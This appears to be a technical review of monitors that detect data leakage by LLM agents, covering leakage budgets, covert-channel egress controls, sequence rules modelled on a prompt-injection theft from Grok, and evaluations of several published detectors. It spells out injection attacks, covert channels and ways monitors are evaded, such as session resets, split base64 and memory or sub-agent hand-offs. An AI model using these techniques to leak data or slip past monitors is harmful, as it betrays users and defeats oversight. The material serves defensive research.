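A monitor can estimate how much each answer reveals and keep a running total, as Chauhan and Revankar's NIMBUS component does. NIMBUS uses a trained model, called a critic, to compare the agent's latest answer with the real secrets in the context and with 16 alternative sets, taking the conversation so far into account. If the answer reveals nothing, the critic can't distinguish the real set from the alternatives. The more the answer reveals, the more strongly the critic should favour the real set.

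The critic gives the real set a score of a₀ and the alternatives scores of a₁ to a₁₆. NIMBUS converts these into p, the share that goes to the real set:

p = exp(a₀) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₁₆))

The leakage score for that turn, in bits, is:

I = log₂ 17 + log₂ p = log₂(17p)

When the critic can't tell the sets apart, p is 1/17 and the score is 0. When p is ½, the score is 3.09 bits. The maximum, when p is 1, is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. An answer that contains an entire password therefore scores no higher than one that reveals just enough to distinguish the password from 16 others. Chauhan and Revankar use their activation probe and canary detector to catch large single leaks instead.

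NIMBUS adds up the scores. It starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 90 per cent of a budget and blocks the answer at 100 per cent. In the main test, the budget was 10 bits and two turns could contribute at most 8.17, so NIMBUS could not remove text or block an answer before the third turn.

The test used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, and each conversation included four to eight attempts to leak a little of a secret. NIMBUS detected leaks in 90 per cent of the conversations, at turn 9 on average. A canary search caught 6 per cent, and Llama Guard, a general safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12 per cent. Because the test had only 50 conversations, the true rate for NIMBUS could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent. Chauhan and Revankar also built the conversations themselves.

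In the conversations that NIMBUS missed, the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. A thief who needs only part of a secret can therefore succeed in a short session. Even if NIMBUS detects the leak at turn 9, several useful pieces of the secret may already have been sent. Chauhan and Revankar analysed the severity of partial leaks internally but did not publish the figures.

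NIMBUS could also block harmless answers in long conversations. It blocked none in the test, but no conversation there lasted more than 20 turns. If harmless answers scored an average of 0.05 bits each, a 200-turn conversation would use up the whole budget.

The total can also understate what has leaked, because NIMBUS's estimator, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the information in an answer. If the total is 5 bits, more than 5 bits may have leaked. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes certified upper bounds on covert signalling. The operator has to declare how much could still leak through channels the system can't fully close, such as message timing or tool use, and include that amount in any security claim.

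### A budget for each destination

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that limits how much hidden data an agent can send to one destination over time. Each destination has an allowance, measured in bits, that refills at a steady rate. The monitor estimates the most hidden data a message could carry and deducts that amount. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

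Each base64 character has 64 (2⁶) possible values, so a block of n characters can carry at most 6n bits. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 600 bits for sending data to a destination, and the allowance refills at 60 bits an hour. A message containing an 80-character block uses 480 bits and leaves 120. The agent must then wait six hours for the allowance to return to 480 before it can send another such message. Over the first 24 hours, it can send at most 600 + 24 × 60 = 2,040 bits, which is 340 base64 characters or 255 bytes, enough for a few sentences of plain text.

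This would make stealing a large file extremely slow, but it wouldn't protect a short key. A 128-bit key fits into 22 base64 characters, which count as 132 bits, so four such keys could leave at once. An allowance below 132 bits would stop even one, but it would also stop many harmless requests. A signed link with a 256-bit signature in base64, for example, counts as 258 bits. Metere deliberately overestimates what a message could carry and acknowledges that the monitor may count legitimate attachments and random identifiers against the allowance.

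Splitting the data doesn't help the attacker if the monitor counts every piece against the allowance. But the pieces are hard to recognise because any four-letter English word is also valid base64. Counting all short strings would use up the allowance on ordinary prose, but a monitor that ignored them could miss a secret sent four characters at a time. Metere's list of tested channels includes a base64 block but not one split into small pieces.

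### Rewriting text before it leaves

A covert channel carries data through a feature that nobody intended for that purpose, such as invisible characters in a message or the delay between two messages. Metere's monitor removes many of these channels by normalising text before sending it. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with ordinary ones, and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. The monitor makes these changes to the message itself, not to a copy as in a canary search, so it can destroy a hidden message without detecting it.

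These changes can damage text in some languages, although Metere describes them as lossless and applies them from the first day. Removing invisible characters would misspell Persian words that use one to keep certain letters apart, and replacing every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would ruin a Russian email. Normalisation would also erase canaries made of invisible characters or look-alike letters, so a monitor should search for those canaries before normalising.

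Further stages remove extra spaces and repeated punctuation, and replace synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one standard form. An optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message. This might remove patterns that fixed rules miss, but the text could contain hostile instructions for that model too. A stolen conversation written in plain English would still be readable after all these changes, because they are meant to preserve its meaning.

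To measure what still gets through, Metere built programs that hide random bits in messages and matching programs that try to recover them. He calculated the mutual information between each hidden bit, X, and the recovered bit, Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

If the receiver recovers every bit correctly, the result is 1 bit for each hidden bit. If the receiver can only guess, it is 0. Metere also corrected for the slight overestimate that small samples produce. The results for text, from 20 trials per channel and setting, were:

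| Where the data was hidden | Capacity left with default settings | Capacity left with every stage enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, text-direction controls, look-alike letters, field order | 0% | 0% |
| Number of spaces, repeated punctuation, synonyms, base64 blocks | 100% | 0% |
| Time between messages | Not reported | 0% |

By default, the monitor flagged all the channels in the second row in every trial but let the messages through, because those stages initially only record what they would have done. The result for spaces is odd, since Metere also gives an example in which the always-active stage removes extra spaces.

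Closing the timing channel required sending messages on a fixed schedule, which makes users wait. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of that channel open. The agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message at all.

Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor, and tested its product against his own attack programs. The zero result therefore means only that these programs recovered nothing, and a new way of hiding data could do better. The results also don't show how many harmless messages the monitor would delay, cancel or distort with every stage enforcing, which a company would need to know before choosing that setting.

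### Restarted sessions and shared destinations

NIMBUS keeps a total for only one conversation, and Chauhan and Revankar warn that an attacker could reset it by starting a new session. If every session stayed just below 9 bits, 15 sessions could leak a 128-bit key without triggering either response. The defender can keep one total for each secret across all sessions, but small scores from months of harmless use will then add up too. If the total declines over time, a patient attacker can keep leaking data slowly without triggering a response. A company can reset the total for a password whenever it changes the password, since the pieces that leaked earlier are then useless, but it can't do the same for a medical history.

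Metere's allowance belongs to the destination, so a new conversation does not refill it, as long as the record survives software restarts. If ten agents contact the same destination and each keeps its own record, an attacker who controls all ten gets ten allowances, or 20,400 bits on the first day in the earlier example. A shared record prevents this, but one busy agent can then use up the allowance and hold up the others. An attacker with many host names also gets many allowances, unless the defender sets a combined limit for unfamiliar destinations.

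A monitor that looks across sessions may still miss the connection between them. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three ways of having a language model search user messages for 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Another model then rewrote suspicious sessions to make each look innocent by itself.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks |
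|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| All sessions in one long log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A memory of up to 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The rewriting model targeted the monitor that read each session separately, so that monitor's decline is unsurprising. But the monitor with the full log did no better, even though all the messages fitted into its context. Azarafrooz suggests that the many ordinary messages obscured the few suspicious ones, which would explain why a short, selective memory worked best. The study is small, comes from a vendor, Intrinsec AI, and covers only incoming messages. A monitor for outbound requests would also have to select what to remember, because it can't keep every short value that every agent has ever sent.

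## Alerts on a sequence of actions

Canary searches, payload inspection and leakage budgets all depend on what an outbound message contains. A sequence alert depends on what the agent did before sending it. Agents often open unfamiliar websites, and they sometimes run code that decrypts a file. It is much rarer for an agent to read a stranger's page, decrypt part of it and then open an address from the decrypted text.

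### Traces, events and sequence rules

Each user message, model message, tool call or tool result in a trace is an event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the session, the recipient, the source of the data and how far to trust that source.

A sequence rule is a set of conditions on several events in one trace. Some conditions concern a single event, such as the agent running code, and others connect events, such as one coming before another. The rule matches if the trace contains events that meet every condition, whatever else happened in between.

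Security teams already write such rules for ordinary computer logs. Elastic's *EQL syntax reference* describes rules that can require events to share a value such as a user name, occur in a given order, and fall within a set time of the first event. A rule can also require that an event did not occur, such as a logout within five seconds of a login. Rule languages for agents have similar features. In the language described in AgentGuard's *DSL Basic Structure*, a rule can specify whether one tool call must directly follow another or may come any number of calls later.

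### The rule for fetch, decrypt and navigate

The pattern from the Grok attack can be written as a rule in three strengths:

```
For each outbound call N that the agent proposes,
look back through the trace for a fetch F and a code run D.

Order rule. Alert if:
  SESSION     F, D and N belong to the same session
  ORDER       F finished before D began, and D finished before N
  WINDOW      no more than 30 minutes separate F and N
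  UNTRUSTED   F's address is not on the list of trusted sources
  DECRYPTION  D turned encrypted data into readable data

Flow rule. All of the above, and:
  FLOW        D's input includes encrypted data from F's result,
              and N's host appears in D's output

New-host rule. All of the above, and:
  NEW HOST    no earlier session contacted N's host
```

The time window reduces coincidental matches, but an attacker can wait until any limit has passed. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) counts calls instead of minutes. It keeps the last ten calls and checks for a network call within five steps of a sensitive read, because the attacks in the study took four to seven calls. But an agent doing research could easily load more than ten pages between the hostile page and the theft.

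The harness should use its own record of the address it contacted to decide whether a source is trusted, because a page's author can write any description of the page. The harness can recognise decryption by looking for decryption functions in the code or by checking whether unreadable input produced readable output.

The flow condition is necessary because a legitimate session and a hijacked one can contain the same calls in the same order. Kekatos and colleagues compare two sessions in which a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The payee's account number comes from the transaction records in the legitimate session, but appears only in the text of an email in the hijacked one. A rule based only on the order of calls would flag both sessions or neither, while a rule that checks where the account number came from can distinguish them.

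Some products describe rules in terms of data flow when the rules check only the order of events. The arrow operator in Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* means only that one event comes after another, although the page presents it as a way to stop sensitive data from leaking. One of the page's examples raises an alarm when a user's message contains an access key and the agent later creates a pull request (a proposed change to a software project). The pull request in the example mentions a key but doesn't contain it. AgentGuard's derived_from_tool function currently checks only whether the agent called the named tool earlier in the session, so a rule that uses it also checks only order.

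The rule treats a host as new unless the agent contacted it in an earlier session. If contact in the current session also counted, fetching the hostile page would make the attacker's own host familiar before the theft. Kekatos and colleagues similarly propose trusting only payees the user dealt with before the session began. If a company shares one list of familiar hosts among all its agents, the first successful theft would add the attacker's host to that list. The company should therefore add a host only after someone has approved it, or at least remove any host named in an alert.

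### A trace modelled on the Grok attack

The following trace is invented, but its events follow Adversa AI's description.

| Time | Event | Resolved details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | User message | A request to summarise a page on gardening.example |
| 10:00:02 | Fetch | The page comes from gardening.example, which is not a trusted source, and contains an encrypted block |
| 10:00:09 | Code run | The input contains the encrypted block; the output is readable and names collector.example |
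| 10:00:14 | Open address | The host is collector.example; a parameter contains "Sam Reed, Leeds, Premium, My knee hurts at night" |

The order rule matches because the agent fetched an untrusted page, decrypted something and contacted an outside host, all within 12 seconds. The flow rule also matches because the encrypted block went from the page into the code, which output the host's name. If no earlier session had contacted collector.example, the new-host rule matches too.

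The rule needs resolved arguments because the monitor recognises decryption from the code itself and identifies the host from the final address. If the arguments contained only a template with a placeholder for the host, neither the flow condition nor the new-host condition would work.

Unlike a canary search, the rule would still work if the agent encrypted the user's details before sending them, because none of its conditions depends on reading those details. The flow condition tracks the host's name, which the harness needs in readable form to make the connection. This condition can fail if the model or the program builds the name from pieces, because the complete name then never appears in the program's output.

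Software that evaluates the rule can also miss part of an attack. Elastic says its engine does not look for every possible match, because that would be too slow on large data sets. For each shared value, here the session, it keeps at most one unfinished match at each stage, and it does not reuse a completed match. Grok opened two addresses. The first would complete the sequence, but the second would match nothing unless the agent had fetched and decrypted again in between. One alert is enough to start an investigation, but a harness that blocked only matching calls would let the second address through. The pseudocode avoids this by looking back through the trace for every outbound call.

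The engine also replaces an older unfinished match with a newer one at the same stage. If the agent had loaded a harmless page between the hostile one and the decryption, an order rule would still trigger an alert, but the alert would list the harmless page as the source.

### Harmless work with the same steps

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fetch an encrypted configuration file from a supplier's server, decrypt it, and open the supplier's dashboard at the address given inside. If the supplier's server is not on the trusted list, the order rule raises an alarm, and so does the flow rule, because the address did come from the decrypted file. The new-host rule raises an alarm only if no earlier session has used the dashboard.

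The company could put the supplier's server on the trusted list, which would silence all three rules. But they would also stay silent if an attacker later changed the file. A safer solution is to let the developer's approval cancel the alert. Kekatos and colleagues use a monitor that ignores a database deletion if the agent obtained confirmation first, and raises an alarm on an export with no earlier approval. They recommend tying each approval to the exact payee and amount, so that permission for one payment doesn't cover another. Here, the approval would be tied to the exact host. The developer can't approve the host in advance because nobody knows the address until the agent has decrypted the file, so the agent has to stop and ask at that point.

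The flow condition is more useful for avoiding false alarms from coincidences. An agent might read a forum post, decrypt the user's own backup and then open an unfamiliar documentation site that the user named. The order rule would raise an alarm, but the flow rule would not, because nothing from the forum went into the decryption and the site's address did not come from the decrypted data.

### Attacks that break the sequence

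If the hostile page gives its instructions in plain text, the agent has nothing to decrypt and none of the rules match. They could make decryption optional. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines each attack chain as an ordered list of steps with a minimum number that must match, so a chain can raise an alarm even if a step is missing. But without the decryption step, the new-host rule would match whenever an agent fetches an untrusted page and then opens a new host that the page named, which also happens when an agent follows an ordinary link to an unfamiliar site.

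The rule also misses a theft if the program that decrypts the instructions sends the data itself, because the trace then shows one code run and no separate outbound call. The operator can cut off the code runner's network access, as Google apparently does for Gemini, or monitor the machine it runs on.

Stored memory can carry an attack from one session into another. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an agent that reads a hostile note and saves its instruction to memory. In a later session, after the note has been removed, the agent completes the expense summary its user asked for but names the wrong company as the recipient. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests a longer gap. The agent stores the instruction in session one, does harmless work in sessions two and three, and meets the trigger in session four. The researchers wipe the conversation history between sessions but keep the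 memory.

In such a case the fetch and the decryption might happen on Monday and the outbound call on Thursday, so the sequence fails both the session condition and the time window. To connect the events, the harness has to save the source of a memory along with its text. When the agent later reads the memory, the monitor can treat that as a new fetch from the original page and restart the time window. The tool in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) does something similar with private data. It saves its labels at the end of a session and reloads them at the start of the next, so it can track a confidential forecast that the agent stores on day one and uses in a report on day four.

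This works only if every store keeps the labels. Azarafrooz points out that a database row, a file in shared storage or a queued job can also carry information between sessions, often with no record of where it came from. In one of his examples, a secret starts in a configuration file. In a later session, an agent summarises it as an innocent-looking sentence in a weekly digest, and in another session the digest is sent out as an attachment to a status update.

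Sub-agents cause a similar problem within a single task. Suppose the main agent fetches the page and decrypts the instructions, then asks a browser sub-agent with its own log to open an address. The main agent's log ends with the handover, and the sub-agent's log contains only a website visit. PromptArmor demonstrated a theft through a sub-agent in Google's Antigravity, a programming tool. According to Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a hostile integration guide made the main agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then have a browser sub-agent send them out by visiting a malicious site. A monitor could connect the two logs if the harness gave both agents the same task identifier and recorded the handover as an event.

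| Invented trace | Attack? | Order rule | Flow rule | New-host rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on Grok | Yes | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Plain instructions, no decryption | Yes | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Spread over two sessions through memory | Yes | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Outbound call made by a sub-agent with its own log | Yes | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Encrypted configuration file, familiar dashboard | No | Alert | Alert | No alert |
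| Encrypted configuration file, first visit to dashboard | No | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| Forum post, unrelated backup, new documentation site | No | Alert | No alert | No alert |

These examples are deliberately hard, so the table does not show how often each outcome occurs in practice. Each added condition can only remove alerts, so the stricter rules cannot catch an attack that the order rule misses, and they can miss one that it catches. For example, if the attacker had received the data through a Google Form, as in the Superhuman leak, the new-host rule would not have raised an alert, because almost every company's agents have contacted Google before.

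### Checking the call before it goes out

In the trace modelled on Grok, the last event is the call that sends out the private data, so the rule can prevent the theft only if the harness checks that call before running it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps a trace listing each call's inputs, outputs and tool state, and checks whether the trace would still obey the rules if the proposed call were added to the end. In AgentGuard, the rule's author chooses whether a rule is checked when the agent requests a call or after the call is completed. Only a check at the request can stop the call. AgentGuard also allows any call that no rule matches, so a mistake in a rule usually lets the call go ahead.

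A match may not block anything, so this is worth testing. Yang describes a theft in which an agent reads a file of secrets, encodes it and tries to send it out. The first two steps pass as low risk, and AgentTrust is supposed to block the third. But in the published algorithm, a matching chain only raises the action's risk level, and no step changes the verdict to a block.

ChainWatch, proposed by Narayan and colleagues, has five rules. Two of them block, including one for sensitive data that the agent reads and then transmits. The other three are weaker and only warn a person. ChainWatch is only a design, and they evaluated it by tracing five attacks by hand. For one attack, they report a critical alert, although the only rule that matches is one they define as a warning.

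### Adversa AI's advice

Adversa AI recommends alerting on the whole chain of actions, such as untrusted content entering the context, code running, and the agent then contacting a host that the software project doesn't depend on or writing outside its assigned area. This rule is broader than the one above because it covers any code, not just code that decrypts something. It also suits coding agents better than chat assistants, because a software project downloads its components from a fairly stable set of hosts, while a person browsing with Grok might reasonably visit any site.

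The firm calls an unreadable block with instructions for decrypting it "a review signal, never a blocking filter". Blocking all such content would stop legitimate work with files like the developer's configuration file, and it would not stop an attack in plain text. The monitor can instead record the combination and give more weight to any outbound call that follows. A reviewer could also check where the key came from. In the Grok attack, the page contained both the key and the encrypted block, whereas a company that encrypts a file to keep it secret would normally store the key elsewhere.

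Two other recommendations would reduce the need for alerts. One is to have a separate model, with no tools or credentials, read untrusted content and pass only structured data to the main agent. This is easy if the agent needs a price or a date, but harder if the user wants a summary, because a summary is free text and could carry the hostile instructions. Adversa also recommends that a person confirm each new destination after seeing the resolved arguments, and that the harness refuse the call if nobody is available. In the Grok case, the user would have seen their own health questions in the address.

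Adversa sells a product that follows this advice. It links model calls, tool calls and activity on the machine into chains, and lowers an agent's trust level as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. In Adversa's test on a coding agent, the product stopped the attack at the decryption step, before any outbound call. The test therefore doesn't show how well the product detects a suspicious call at the end of a chain.

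### Untrusted input, private data and outside contact

Decryption was incidental to the Grok theft, which depended on the combination that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned about. A more general rule can look for untrusted content, private data and outside contact directly:

```
Start each task with two marks switched off.

  UNTRUSTED  switch on when content from an untrusted source
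             enters the context
  PRIVATE    switch on when private data enters the context

When the agent proposes to contact an outside host,
alert if both marks are on.
```

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design principle. Without supervision, such as a person's approval, an agent should do at most two of these in one session: process untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. Meta describes the attack as a chain from untrusted input to private data to outside contact. A detector should accept the first two steps in either order, because Grok's context already contained private data, the user's prompts, when the hostile page arrived.

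The rule also has to classify individual calls rather than whole tools. Willison mentions a GitHub tool that could read public issues, read private code and create pull requests. A log of an attack through it might list the same tool three times, so the monitor needs the arguments to identify which call read a stranger's text, which read private code and which published something.

If the harness carries both marks through stored memory and handovers to sub-agents, this rule raises an alarm on all four attacks in the table. It also raises a false alarm on all three harmless traces, and limiting the rule to new hosts removes only the one for the familiar dashboard. The problem is worse for a chat assistant. Because the conversation is private, the private mark is on from the user's first message. The untrusted mark comes on with the first web page, so every later visit to a website raises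 an alarm.

Meta suggests that some agents can avoid this by changing permissions partway through a task. An agent can first search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The marks would never both be on while the agent could still send anything. This would suit a research agent that finishes its searches before it opens company files, but not an assistant like Grok, which has to browse with the user's conversation in its context.

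## How well sequence detectors tell attacks from ordinary work

Researchers have tested several sequence detectors on recorded agent sessions to measure how often they catch attacks and how often they interrupt ordinary work. Most of these detectors learn from examples instead of applying a written rule like the one for fetch, decrypt and navigate. Some use the order of the calls, while others use the text inside them or a record of where each value came from.

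### Attacks in recorded tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained classifiers to decide whether a whole session contained an attack. The main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Its agents work through 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches, and the attacker changes the arguments of their tool calls, the tools' responses, or both. A second set, ATBench, has 502 harmless sessions and 497 attacked ones, typically with two or three tool calls each.

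Zavrak compared two kinds of information about each tool call, metadata and content. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number calculated from its arguments. The content consisted of embeddings of the arguments and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts get similar numbers.

The main measure is the area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. A graph neural network, a model that passes information between linked calls, scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The attacks mostly changed values and not the list of tools, so a log of tool names contained little evidence of them. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many small decision trees, scored 0.975 with content. It caught 92.7 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1 per cent of the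 harmless sessions.

All these figures come from tests on tasks that the classifier had not seen in training. A random division of the data would have put sessions of the same task on both sides. Since each task needs particular tools, a classifier could then recognise the task and recall whether its training sessions were mostly attacks. Zavrak measured the effect on one of the graph networks:

| Information | New tasks in the test | Random division |
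|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The lower figures are the better guide for a company, because its agents will keep getting requests that no training set contains. Even these figures may be too high, because all the attacks in RAS-Eval targeted one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight models. A classifier that reads content might partly be recognising glm-4-flash's writing style rather than the attacks. Zavrak could not test this because the data set has too few harmless sessions from that model.

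ATBench was much harder, and the best classifier on it scored 0.784, caught 61.3 per cent of attacks and flagged 21.1 per cent of harmless sessions. Within RAS-Eval, a graph network caught 86.9 per cent of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 36.8 per cent of the 57 that changed arguments alone. This matters for leak detection because the only unusual thing about a theft may be a wrong destination in the arguments. The classifiers also work only on complete sessions, so they can't report a theft until the session has ended.

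### Learning the normal order of a workflow

Zavrak cites an earlier detector, TraceAegis, as having an F1 above 0.94. The formula for this score, in which recall is another name for the detection rate, is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The result is high only if both are high. With a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963, for example, F1 is 0.965.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from harmless traces of one workflow. The first example is a clinic agent that takes a patient's symptoms, finds the right department and fetches its checklist. TraceAegis works out which tools must run before others and which can run in either order. The symptom lookup always comes first, but a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can go to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. It then splits the traces into short paths and has a language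 model summarise when each is appropriate, such as orthopaedics for knee or arm pain. It flags a new trace if the path is unfamiliar, or if the path is familiar but doesn't fit the case, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and one that handles purchase requests, each with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces. F1 ranged from 0.814 to 0.965 for the clinic and from 0.739 to 0.936 for purchasing, depending on which language model TraceAegis used. The figure Zavrak cites therefore describes only the better clinic results. The published scores imply that the best clinic version wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless traces, and the worst about 108.

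In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had planted in a system for finding software vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for this test. The company's system also followed five fixed stages, so TraceAegis had a correct order to learn, whereas a general-purpose web-browsing assistant has no such order.

### A detector that cleared no harmless trace

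In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter language model to recognise attack sequences. The 80,851 training examples included 35,026 synthetic traces generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The trained model then labelled 30 other traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| Actual type | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
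|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 harmless traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Zavrak quotes a false-positive rate of 66.7 per cent because the model labelled 10 of the 15 harmless traces malicious. With so few harmless traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 85 per cent. The model was no use for telling attacks from harmless traces, since it labelled harmless traces malicious slightly more often than attacks.

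The detector's precision was 9/19, or 0.474, and its recall was 9/15, or 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.529. A detector that labelled all 30 traces malicious would have scored 0.667. F1 ignores how many harmless traces a detector correctly clears, so a detector that flags every trace can still score well.

The model labelled a routine job as data theft when an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. It labelled a trace in which an agent read a password file and then contacted attacker.com as merely suspicious. Del Rosario rewrote the prompt to explain that most business workflows are harmless, and added worked examples almost identical to those two cases, but the results did not change.

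Del Rosario says the model learned to treat almost any series of steps as a threat because an estimated 90 per cent of its training data concerned attacks. The model correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of multiple-choice security questions, but a good score on such questions can't replace testing a detector on ordinary traces.

### Why data is hard to follow through a language model

A detector could avoid many false alarms if it could trace where each value came from. In ordinary software, engineers can do this with taint tracking. They label data from an untrusted source, and the tracker copies the label whenever an instruction copies the data or calculates with it. The tracker can identify exactly which values each instruction used.

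A tracker can't follow data through a language model this way, because the model reads its whole context at once and the log doesn't show which parts influenced a given word. The tracker could label everything the model writes after reading an untrusted page, but that would label every later call, including the harmless ones. If it looks for matching text instead, it misses anything the model has paraphrased.

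*Ghost in the Agent* describes an even harder case, in which an email causes an agent to forward its user's messages. The forwarded messages contain nothing from the email, although the agent would not have sent them without it.

### Checking where each argument came from

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent's own model report the source of every argument it writes. The model must name the earlier tool call or user request that supplied the value, and state whether it copied, derived or made up the value. The harness removes these notes before running the tool. Agent-Sentry uses them to draw a graph that connects each argument to its source, then checks the proposed action in up to three steps:

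1. An XGBoost classifier estimates the probability of an attack from 17 features of the graph, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources. Agent-Sentry allows the action if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or more.
2. For cases in between, it looks up recipients, account numbers and similar values in a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows known values from trusted sources.
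3. A language model judges whatever remains. It sees the user's request, the proposed action, the sources and short excerpts from them.

The graph helps when the same value is legitimate in one task and part of an attack in another. In Sequeira and Iqbal's example, a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and a hidden instruction tells it to email a woman named Lily. Other users have good reasons to email Lily, so a list of approved addresses must either allow the attack or block their requests. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from a tool's output and passes the case to the judge, which finds that the user didn't ask to email anyone.

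Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system on 3,299 harmless and 2,081 attacked traces from seven kinds of agent, including banking, travel and shopping agents. They also tried it on the original tasks of two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, without training it on them. A second version replaced the classifier with rules that combine 11 hand-written checks.

| Test | Classifier: harmless runs allowed | Classifier: attacks blocked | Rules: harmless runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked |
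|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from their own benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 64.4% | 90.9% | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The classifier version stopped more than a third of harmless runs on the original tasks. Many of those tasks keep the details in a file, as in "read payments.txt and pay the bill", so the correct account number comes from an untrusted source, as an attacker's would. Sequeira and Iqbal consider such requests unrealistic and wrote their own benchmark with more detailed requests, but people delegate this way, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

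The abstract gives better results for the original tasks, where the rules allowed 95.1 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 94.3 per cent of attacks, but those rules were built and tested on the same traces. On traces held back from training, the rules allowed 87.1 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 93.2 per cent of attacks.

The judge also did well without the other two steps. With a tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0 per cent of harmless runs and blocked 95.4 per cent of attacks on the larger benchmark. With an untuned prompt, the figures fell to 82.0 and 75.5 per cent. The first two steps therefore mainly save time and reduce reliance on a judge that hostile text might manipulate. A judgment takes 1.2 seconds, and the classifier version needed one for only 3.1 per cent of actions.

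Agent-Sentry might still miss a theft like Grok's. It checks only the tools that the operator lists as actions, and it treats reading outside data as retrieval. Grok leaked the conversation by opening web addresses, so the operator would have to list the tool that opens them as an action. The encrypted page didn't contain the attacker's host name in readable form, so if the operator trusted the code runner's output, the host name would appear to come from a trusted source. Agent-Sentry compares reported sources with the actual text to catch false reports, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that it still depends on a model the attacker may have influenced.

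### Auditing the trace afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* presents NeuroTaint, which looks for the influence of untrusted content after the agent has acted. It first searches a risky call for a canary that it added to the untrusted content, whereas canaries usually mark the user's data. It then looks for text that the call shares with the untrusted content and for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it replaces the untrusted content in the log with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call, treating a "no" as evidence of influence.

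The test used 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reached or influenced a risky call. The comparison system, FIDES, tracks labels on data. According to the study, it treats a path from an untrusted source to a risky tool as strong evidence of a flow. The table shows the overall results and some of the scenario types.

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint alarms | FIDES alarms |
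|---|---|---|---|
| All with real influence | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Influence on the agent's decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Untrusted source and risky call, but no influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint's overall F1 was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. Its main weakness shows in the last row, where it wrongly reported a shared topic as a flow of data in every case. An agent that reads several pages on one subject and then writes a report could easily trigger the same error.

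There are two reasons to doubt the size of the gap. First, FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests a problem in connecting it to them. Second, the study's "safe-control policies" required a similarity score of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for ordinary comparisons. If the harmless scenarios ran with that stricter setting, it would help explain why NeuroTaint raised only one alarm in 140, but a real monitor couldn't do the same because it doesn't know in advance which sessions are harmless.

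The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. When they ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. The benchmark still counted a scenario as a miss if the stronger model had ignored the hostile content and left nothing to find, so the lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that the audit got worse.

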